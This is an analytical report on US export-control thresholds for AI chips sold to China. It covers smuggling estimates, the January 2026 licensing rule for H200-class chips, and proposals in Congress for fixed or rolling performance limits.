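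Clustering, or linking many weaker machines to do the work of a stronger one, was already a problem for export limits in the 1990s. By 1999 engineers had built clusters from off-the-shelf parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and GAO concluded that a limit of 28,000 MTOPS on single computers could not stop anyone from obtaining that much computing power. But clusters had weaknesses. In 1995 the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, which mattered little for independent tasks but a great deal for weather models. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that running clusters was harder than building them.

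AI developers routinely cluster chips, so any legal chip could become part of a larger system. BIS has tried to prevent this by limiting performance density, which the MTOPS rules did not do. Clustering used to save money, but with AI chips it often costs more, because computing power is far more expensive when bought as weakened chips such as the H20. Gaming cards are the exception, though the links between them are slow, much like those between workstations in 1995.

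The floor for AI chips may already be above the American limit of 4,800 TPP. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about two and a half times that. Under the 1995 test, the limit would be too low, which is the basic case for a rolling threshold. But the test is based on whether a country can get one computer of a given power. For training AI models, the total number of chips matters more, and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. A ban on chips slower than Huawei's can therefore still reduce China's total computing power.

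The ceiling is harder to define because a training run has no minimum speed for each chip. A developer can use more chips or wait longer, whereas a weather forecast needs a computer fast enough to finish before the weather arrives. Running a finished model often takes only one server, and even strict enforcement is unlikely to keep a few servers from an army. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also cited nuclear weapons design as a reason for the chip controls, but Goodman and colleagues had concluded by 1995 that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working bomb. Among military uses, chip controls can probably best restrict the training of very large models, which takes thousands of chips at once.

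## Whether smuggling has grown as forecast in 2023

In October 2023, researchers published two forecasts that chip smuggling into China would grow, partly because the US performance threshold would stay the same while chips improved. Smuggling grew much more than they expected, but most of the growth seems to have come from new chips that almost any threshold would have banned.

### The forecasts and the later estimates

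Grunewald and Aird made the more detailed forecast, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The table compares it with Epoch AI's later medians, in chips per year.

| Year | Forecast of October 2023 (95% interval) | Epoch AI's estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | hundreds (25–5,000) | – |
| 2024 | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 5,500 (150–200,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

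The estimate for 2025 is 51 times the forecast. Grunewald and Aird gave a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips, which fits a lognormal distribution with the interval in the table. Under that distribution, there was a less than 2% chance of more than 280,000 chips and about a 5% chance of more than 110,000, the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

The forecast looks too low even without Epoch AI's model. The batch of Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 held about 16,000 chips, three times the forecast for the whole year.

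The 2025 forecast assumed that people or groups linked to the Chinese state would try to smuggle on a large scale, and that nobody would introduce new measures against them. Neither assumption clearly held. Most known smugglers are dealers and private companies, though they may still count as linked to the state, because the definition included tacit endorsement and selling controlled chips is legal in China. Later in October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to a few dozen more countries. If either assumption was wrong, there should have been less smuggling than forecast, so a wrong assumption can't explain why there was more.

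In their 2023 paper for CNAS, Fist and Grunewald expected a serious smuggling effort to bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The later estimate is above the range they expected but within the range of their simulations.

The 2023 figure is harder to check because none of the later models covers that year. The Earthmade case is one clue. Kovar reports payments of $176 million in 2024. If the rest of the alleged $300 million was for 2023, it would have bought about 3,500 chips at the price of Earthmade's one known order, and a single company would have come close to the top of the forecast range.

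### Why the forecast was too low

Grunewald and Aird were roughly right about how many chips would exceed the threshold. They assumed that manufacturers would make about 5 million leading chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Jensen Huang as putting Nvidia's output that year at 4 million to 5 million. Their forecast was too low on the share that would be smuggled. 5,500 chips would have been about 0.1% of production, while 280,000 is about 6%, which is above Grunewald and Aird's upper limit of 4%.

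The 2023 forecasters had considered the method that smugglers allegedly used in the largest cases. In their scenario, about two cloud companies would act as fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year and sending 80% of them to China. Their simulation gave a median of 14,000 chips. They thought the fronts would avoid orders big enough to attract press attention, but Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, bought about 80,000 chips in two years. An expert on export enforcement had told them that such a scheme could go on for years unnoticed. They still lowered their overall forecast, partly because they felt large-scale smuggling was "harder in practice than it seems from afar".

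Grunewald later revised these assumptions in a model he built with Fist (CNAS 2025), which allows for more and larger front companies. Its middle values give about six times as many purchases as the 2023 scenario.

The forecast of smuggling costs was more accurate. Grunewald and Aird estimated that using a cloud company as a front would add about 3% to the cost of each chip, with a range of 0.2% to 70%. The 14% premium on smuggled B300 servers in late 2025 was within that range.

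Grunewald and Aird also could not have known how soon the legal alternatives would disappear. They guessed that there would be almost no smuggling if Nvidia could supply enough A800s and H800s. Chinese companies could still buy the H800 when they made that forecast, but BIS banned both chips the month it was published, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20.

This change in the rules widened the gap between lawful and banned chips more than technical progress did. The H100 has the same TPP as the H800, which was lawful before the change, but 6.7 times that of the H20, which replaced it. The B200 then raised the best American chip's TPP by a factor of 2.3, bringing the gap to about 15 times, and only this later increase came from chips improving while the limit stayed the same.

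### From Hopper to Blackwell

The kinds of chips that smugglers moved give a more direct test of the threshold argument. If old chips staying under the ban had caused the growth, smugglers should have moved more old chips in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's medians instead attribute much of the growth to better chips:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 1.7 times |
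| H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 3.0 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.8 times |

Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Nvidia Hopper chips, mainly H100s and H200s, and that the rest were A100s. For 2025 it assumes a roughly even split between Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell generation. Applying these shares to the median estimates gives about 140,000 Hopper chips and 29,000 A100s in 2024, and about 140,000 each of Hopper and Blackwell chips in 2025. By these estimates, smuggling of older chips was flat or falling, and Blackwell chips accounted for all the growth.

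This calculation is accurate only if the assumed shares are. Epoch AI based the 2025 split on the Financial Times investigation and on the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, all of which involve many B200s. Reporters and prosecutors may notice expensive new servers more readily than a few old cards.

Lifting the ban on older chips would have done little to reduce smuggling in 2024. If the United States had lifted its export ban on the A100 at the start of that year, the number of smuggled chips would have fallen by about 17%, but their total computing power would have fallen by only 6%. Nearly all the other smuggled chips were Hopper chips, the newest that smugglers could then get in quantity.

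### Old chips still on sale

A100s are nearly absent from the large cases. Epoch AI identifies only 466 of the about 157,000 diverted chips on its list as A100s, and these come from the Janford case and two small sellers. Chinese purchasing records show more demand for them. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards between November 2025 and May 2026. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, and found that buyers were still purchasing A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s years after the controls began.

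Some of those chips may have been imported lawfully before BIS banned the export of A100s, A800s and H800s to China. The records show that people still want old chips, but not when the chips entered China.

The same uncertainty applies to repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia's banned chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One company in Shenzhen handled up to 500 chips a month. Repair work depends on the number of chips already in the country, which can keep growing even if smugglers bring in fewer each year.

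Chinese universities also buy newer chips. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in their contracts, at a total cost of 11.9 million yuan (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The average was about $30,000 per chip. An A100 sold for roughly $3,600 in China at the time, so most of the money must have gone on later models. The contracts often listed the chips among many other products, which made them harder for US officials to spot.

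Gaming cards are better evidence that a fixed limit brings new kinds of product into the smuggling trade. Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that the Earthmade allegations involve the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. Both cards exceed 4,800 TPP, which Nvidia's earlier gaming cards did not. The inclusion of the RTX 5090 is odd, since Nvidia launched it in January 2025, after the alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024. Without a count of the cards, we can't tell whether they were a large part of the business.

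### Other explanations for the growth

Several things changed between 2023 and 2025, and they should have had different effects on the smuggled trade:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Old chips stay banned | Smugglers move more old chips each year |
| The gap between lawful and banned chips widens | Demand shifts to the newest chips, and premiums rise |
| The AI boom increases demand | Smuggling, rental and lawful purchases all grow, and premiums rise |
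| Nvidia makes more chips | Smuggling grows with Nvidia's output, and premiums fall |
| The United States restricts the H20 | Smuggling jumps between April and July 2025, then falls |
| China makes too few chips | Smuggling falls as Huawei's output rises |
| Chinese companies rent chips abroad | Smuggling falls while rental is easy |
| Enforcement becomes stricter | Fewer chips arrive, and premiums rise |

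In the 2024 deals with both prices on record, buyers in China paid about 1.3 to 2.1 times the manufacturer's price. By late 2025 they were paying only about 1.1 times the US price for a B300 server, although the estimated number of smuggled chips had risen by two-thirds. If only demand had grown, the premium should have risen, so smugglers must have increased supply at least as fast as demand grew.

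One reason smuggling grew is that Nvidia was making more chips. Huang described its 2025 output as double that of 2024. If so, the smuggled share went from about 7.5% to 6%, a difference within the uncertainty. This supports Fist and Grunewald's argument that more controlled chips worldwide would mean more opportunities for diversion. But the extra chips were mostly new Blackwells, which a rolling threshold would also have banned.

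Supply could not have grown this much without buyers, so the AI boom must also have contributed. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue rose by 68% in its 2026 financial year, almost the same as the estimated rise in smuggled chips. These figures don't separate the Chinese demand caused by the boom from the demand caused by the poor quality of the legal alternatives.

The H20 restriction explains some of the growth. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found during the restriction corresponds to about 24,000 chips, roughly a fifth of the increase between 2024 and 2025. Distributors noticed a drop in sales once Washington lifted the restriction. The newspaper probably missed some sales, but some of those it found would have happened without the restriction. Company-1 had already begun buying servers in 2024, before the restriction.

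Epoch AI's estimate doesn't establish how large this effect was. Its model allows for larger dealers during the months of the restriction, so part of the effect is assumed. The intervals for 2024 and 2025 also overlap too much for the model alone to prove that smuggling grew.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle if Huawei could make enough good chips. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department estimate that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and reports that Huawei planned 300,000 to 400,000. If all were Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 to 300,000 H100s by rated speed, well below the 480,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought in that year. The difference could be larger in practice, because researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100.

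Analysts disagree somewhat about what limits Huawei's chip output. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 under its baseline forecast. The firm's figures, as McGuire reports them, suggest that memory was the bottleneck. Huawei could get enough silicon for 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, but only enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

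The House Select Committee on China (2025) gives a bleaker account of the silicon supply. In a letter to the commerce secretary, its chairman cited a report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. He also cited an analysis that found the 910C contained parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. If Huawei was using up a stock of foreign parts, its 2025 output may overstate what China can make by itself. The chairman and McGuire both opposed selling H200s to China, so they had reason to stress the shortage.

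The shortage helps explain why buyers turned to smugglers, but it explains less clearly why smuggling grew in 2025. China was also short of chips in 2024, and there is no comparable series for Huawei's output to show whether the shortage got worse. The next two years would be a better test. McGuire's middle scenario has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which should reduce smuggling if the chips are good enough. But he expects the best American chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Chinese chips may therefore replace smuggled A100s and H100s long before they replace smuggled Blackwells.

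### Rental and enforcement

Smuggling grew even though Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, but it might have grown more if they couldn't. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. That range is too wide to tell how many smuggled chips each rented chip replaces. Grunewald and Aird pointed out two reasons to prefer owning chips: a provider can cut off a customer overnight, and rental prices include the provider's profit.

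Enforcement did little to limit the trade in 2025, judging by the low premium at the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the smuggling of chip technology to China in the 12 months to May 2026. Of this, $252 million was a fine on Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment. The remaining $168 million or so is less than 2% of the estimated value of the smuggled chip trade in 2025. Penalties that small would hardly have put smugglers out of business, though they also risk prison.

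### What is known about 2026

No one has published an estimate of how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2026. Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to keep rising gradually after 2025. The steep rise in B300 prices suggests that supply fell behind demand, but it does not show whether fewer chips arrived.

Lawful sales did not make up the shortfall. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new licensing policy would let China buy almost 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 arrived. The licences therefore provide little evidence of how much smuggling would fall if China could buy better chips lawfully.

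Both new and older chips continued to turn up in China. Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US export blacklist and has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October. The pair cost 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 per chip, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). In November, Haslam (2026) reported in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* that banned Blackwell equipment was at a data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

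Grunewald also describes Chinese financing documents according to which the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, some companies now use smuggled chips without buying any, so counting buyers would miss part of the demand.

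In the Taiwanese case over 130 B300 servers, prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case brought the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal chip exports. The 2023 forecasters worried mainly about buyers deceiving Nvidia and the server makers, and less about employees helping those buyers.

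Grunewald and Aird recommended six countermeasures, including licences for chip exports to important third countries. They thought the full set would cut the chance of more than 25,000 smuggled chips in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less. BIS waited until November 2026 to add a licence requirement for five countries. Four of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were on Grunewald and Aird's 2023 list of ten likely smuggling routes.

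## Decisions and proposals to move the threshold

The US government has mostly responded to smuggling with prosecutions and new licence requirements. It could also change which chips are illegal to sell. BIS partly did this in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for chips with up to four times the TPP of its 2022 limit of 4,800. Congress is now close to writing the 2022 limit into law.

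### Four ways to set the limit

A fixed limit, such as 4,800, stays the same until the government changes it. Nearly all new data-centre chips already exceed 4,800, so under that limit the banned market now grows only as fast as Chinese demand.

The government could instead set the limit at a fixed fraction, 1/k, of the best American chip's TPP. If the best TPP doubles every d years, today's best chip becomes lawful after d × log₂(k) years, when a new chip has k times its TPP. At Nvidia's recent pace, d is 1.4 years, so a limit at half the best chip's TPP would make each top chip lawful after 1.4 years, and a limit at a quarter would do so after 2.8 years. The banned share of demand would stay roughly constant, but it would probably still be large because AI developers mostly want the newest chips.

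A limit set slightly above the best chip that China makes in volume would rise as Chinese chips improved. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so a 10% margin would put the limit at 13,200. If Chinese chips doubled in TPP every two years, the B200 would become lawful after about 2.9 years. If doubling took three years, the B200 would become lawful after about 4.3 years. When American chips improve faster than Chinese ones, the newest American chips move further above the limit, as they do under a fixed threshold, but older ones gradually become lawful.

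A cap on China's total computing power works differently, because it limits quantity rather than quality:

permitted imports = cap − computing power China already has

Any chip could be lawful until China reached the cap, after which all chips would be banned. The banned market would be the part of Chinese demand that exceeds the cap. If the cap were a percentage of American computing power, it would rise as the United States built more data centres.

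The table applies the four designs to Nvidia's older data-centre chips, using TPP alone and taking the B200 as the best American chip.

| Design | Example | Chips it would release | Banned market as chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 4,800 | None | Takes in nearly all new data-centre chips, then grows with demand |
| Set distance behind the best US chip | 18,000 (half the B200) | A100, H100, H200 | Stays a roughly constant share of demand |
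| Slightly above China's best volume chip | 13,200 | A100 | Loses old chips as Chinese ones match them |
| Cap on total computing power | 10% of the US total | Any, until China reaches the cap | Equals the demand above the cap |

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, BIS kept the TPP threshold at 4,800 but changed how it treats licence applications for some chips above it. These chips still need a licence, but BIS no longer presumes that it will refuse one for a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Two existing products are within both limits. AMD's MI325X is just inside them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits.

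According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. That should stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the 21,000 performance threshold, as it designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits.

An exporter must certify that the sale will not hold up American orders, have an independent laboratory test samples, and meet limits on volume and use:

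- Volume: the total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch.
- Use: the chips may not go to military users. The buyer must screen its remote customers, and the exporter must list those from China, Russia and six other places.

The volume condition caps the quantity of each product separately. The Institute for Security and Technology cited an estimate of almost 1 million H200s for China, which implies American shipments of about 2 million. China's H200s would have about one and a half times the computing power of all the chips smuggled through 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. The cap should hardly grow from there, since American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

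The rule does not require payment, but on 8 December 2025 President Trump had announced that the government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The government collects the fee as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the laboratory has to test the samples in the United States, so each shipment enters the country and incurs the tariff before it goes to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the government chose an import tariff.

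The rise from 4,800 to 21,000 can be converted into years of chip progress:

21,000 ÷ 4,800 = 4.375

log₂(4.375) ≈ 2.13 doublings

The increase from the original limit to the new one equals about 3.0 years of progress at the pace of Nvidia's leading chips, which double in performance every 1.4 years, or about 4.7 years at the pace of AI chips in general, which double every 2.2 years. The original limit was 3.25 years old in January 2026. If it had risen at the pace of Nvidia's leading chips, it would have reached about 24,000 by then, close to the new limit. At the slower pace, it would have reached only about 13,400, too low to allow the H200.

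Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security). But the 21,000 TPP threshold is also fixed. If Nvidia keeps up its recent pace, the best American chip will have more than ten times that TPP by about 2028.

### The H200 sales and their end

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. But by February Beijing was approving imports only selectively, and it sometimes required buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well, under what the Institute for Security and Technology calls a "70:30" ratio. It had also reportedly told companies not to buy foreign chips unless they strictly needed them.

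The first shipments became public only in late August, more than seven months after the rule, when *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported them. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. At roughly $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 80,000 H200s, or fewer if the total includes complete servers. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 in mainland China by November.

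AsiaOne reports that far more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If that is right, they had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales to China, or the number is too high.

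On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice to abandon the market, but also reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. With so many chips apparently stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. That same week, BIS restricted the rental of chips abroad, which left Chinese companies with even fewer lawful options.

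### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

Five months before the January rule, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a different way to raise the limit. In a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he suggested allowing chips that were at most a "marginal improvement" on the best that China could make at home at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would reset this rolling threshold after a yearly assessment by the US intelligence agencies, using TPP, performance density, the speed of links between chips, and memory speed. He also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of the American total.

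Moolenaar wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware without getting enough of it to compete in AI. He argued against setting the limit relative to the best American chips, for example by selling China the fourth-best one, because China's AI would then advance as fast as American chipmaking. Under his proposal, Chinese customers could still rent chips up to the same threshold from American cloud companies, subject to identity checks.

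Which chips Moolenaar's threshold banned would depend heavily on how officials defined it. The H200's TPP is about 32% higher than that of Huawei's 910C, which is hard to call marginal, so the threshold would probably have excluded the H200. A strict limit on memory speed would also ban the H20 again, because although it calculates much more slowly than the 910C, it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.2 for the 910C. Officials would also have to decide whether the 910C counts as Chinese-made, given the evidence that Huawei built some with foreign parts. If they decided it didn't, they would have to base the limit on a weaker chip.

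The definition of the 10% cap is a bigger problem. Moolenaar would count both the chips China makes and the chips foreign companies sell to it. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from these two sources at the end of 2025, out of a world total of about 22 million. The result depends on the American share of the world total, so the table uses a range of assumed shares for illustration.

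| US share of world computing power | Cap at 10% of the US total | Room left, without smuggled chips | Room left, with 660,000 smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 million | None | None |
| 75% | 1.65 million | about 450,000 | None |

A government that left out smuggled chips could therefore approve hundreds of thousands of H200s when China was already over the cap. If it included them, each upward revision of the smuggling estimate would reduce lawful sales, and an estimate as uncertain as Epoch AI's would make the cap very hard to apply. The government would also have to decide whether to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

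The cap also works against Moolenaar's first aim. Every chip Huawei adds uses up some of the allowance, so American companies would have to sell less as Chinese production grew, and China's dependence on them would fall.

BIS has not adopted the rolling threshold or the national cap. Its November 2026 rule on remote access limits total computing power, but it sets the limit separately for each data centre abroad. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

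### Bills that would write a limit into law

Most proposals in Congress would make the limit harder to raise. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would put the 4,800 limit into law and require the government to refuse every licence for a data-centre chip above it. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. It copies the density tests from the 2023 rule and adds limits on memory and link speeds. The memory limit is 4,100 GB/s, just above the H20's 4,000, so the sponsors seem to have wanted to keep that chip legal.

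If the bill became law, only a new act of Congress could change its numbers for the first 30 months. At Nvidia's pace, the TPP of the best American chip would rise about 3.4 times in that period. After that, the executive branch could update the numbers "as it sees fit" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025), though it would first need a majority vote of an inter-agency committee and would have to brief Congress. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025 and does not appear to have moved since.

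The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) has got much further. As introduced, it required BIS to send Congress any proposed licence for a chip above 4,800 at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would need either the president's agreement or two-thirds of both houses. The bill also covered chips with a memory speed of 1,400 GB/s or more, which would include the H20.

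Representative Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, offered a stricter version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 30-day review and added a class of data-centre chips for which BIS would have to refuse every licence:

- chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more;
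- chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed 4,800 or the lower limits based on density.

Because of the cutoff date, BIS could still license an H200 but would have to refuse a chip with identical performance that Nvidia launched in 2027. Chipmakers eventually stop producing old models, so even if the thresholds stayed the same, China would in time have no stronger chips it could lawfully buy new. Mast's text allowed BIS to revise the thresholds only once two years had passed since the government sent Congress a national AI strategy.

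Congressional leaders have since agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

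The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill was not yet law, but Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tang (2026) reported in November, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House but not the Senate.

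### The case for a fixed limit

Supporters of a fixed limit see the growing gap between lawful and banned chips as the purpose of the policy. A limit set at half the best American chip's TPP would instead keep China's lawful chips always about 1.4 years behind.

A limit that keeps China a constant delay behind also lets it buy steadily better chips. If Nvidia keeps up its recent pace, a limit at half the best chip's TPP would let China buy chips 3.6 times as fast as the B200 by 2028. The computing power needed for a given military task does not rise with the limit, so once China can buy enough for that task, it matters little that American companies have faster chips.

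The H200 also shows how a limit can be traded away in negotiations, which would be harder if the limit were set in statute. Trump announced the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and BIS changed its policy after months of lobbying by Nvidia.

Supporters of a rolling threshold can reply that the gap can widen without a fixed number, as long as the limit rises more slowly than American chips improve. A threshold based on Huawei's chips would rise that slowly if McGuire is right that the distance between the best American and Chinese chips will more than triple by late 2027. It would also avoid banning American chips weaker than ones China already makes. This reply works well for the A100 but much less well for the H200, which China wants in large numbers because Huawei cannot make enough comparable chips.

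Putting the limit in law would also make mistakes harder to correct. When Nvidia designed the H800 to get around the 2022 rule, BIS could close the gap within a year. The bills partly address this by adding limits on memory and links, but companies may find another property that the bills do not cover.

### The case against a fixed limit

The most common objection is lost sales. Jensen Huang said in an April interview that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He argues that money from China pays for American research, and that developers who use Nvidia's chips also build their software around them.

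Defenders of the limit can argue, as the Institute for Progress did about the H20, that Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. This argument would be weaker if chips became plentiful, because Nvidia could not then replace a lost sale in China with one elsewhere. The H200 sales were also small, and Beijing was the main obstacle to larger ones. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that Nvidia will lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, but it attributes the loss to the November rule on remote access. Raising the TPP limit for exports to China would not restore the rental business.

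A fixed limit also makes enforcement harder, because old chips stay controlled as new ones are added. Releasing chips from control after four years would make the controlled stock in 2030 about a fifth smaller but free little of its computing power, so investigators could concentrate on the chips that matter most. The case for releasing older chips is stronger because they will be harder to track. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the A100 and H100.

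Licensed sales also need policing. BIS has to check the buyers' security, their remote customers and the total shipped, and most of the evidence is in China, where American officials have little power. Lawful sales can also hide smuggling. Before 2026 any H200 in China was almost certainly contraband, but the purchase record for Northwestern Polytechnical University's two H200s could not show whether someone had smuggled them or resold them after they entered under a licence. A rolling threshold that made old chips lawful without a licence would reduce this problem, because officials would no longer need to track those chips.

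Critics also argue that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Those customers, they say, fund the development of Huawei's next chip and help improve its software. Moolenaar accepts part of this argument, so he wants to let China buy chips slightly better than its own.

But Beijing has protected its chipmakers even when Washington allowed sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology had concluded in February that the H200 policy was not changing China's drive for self-sufficiency. It expected the chips to fill a temporary gap while Chinese production grew. If so, the sales would help China's AI companies without keeping them as long-term customers.

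The H200 episode is only limited evidence of what a higher threshold would do. The offer came with a 25% charge, inspections and the risk that Washington would withdraw it, so Beijing had good reason not to let its companies rely on it. A steadier offer might have attracted more buyers. But Beijing had blocked the H20 in 2025, and it would probably restrict any American chip that competed directly with Huawei's, wherever the United States set the threshold.
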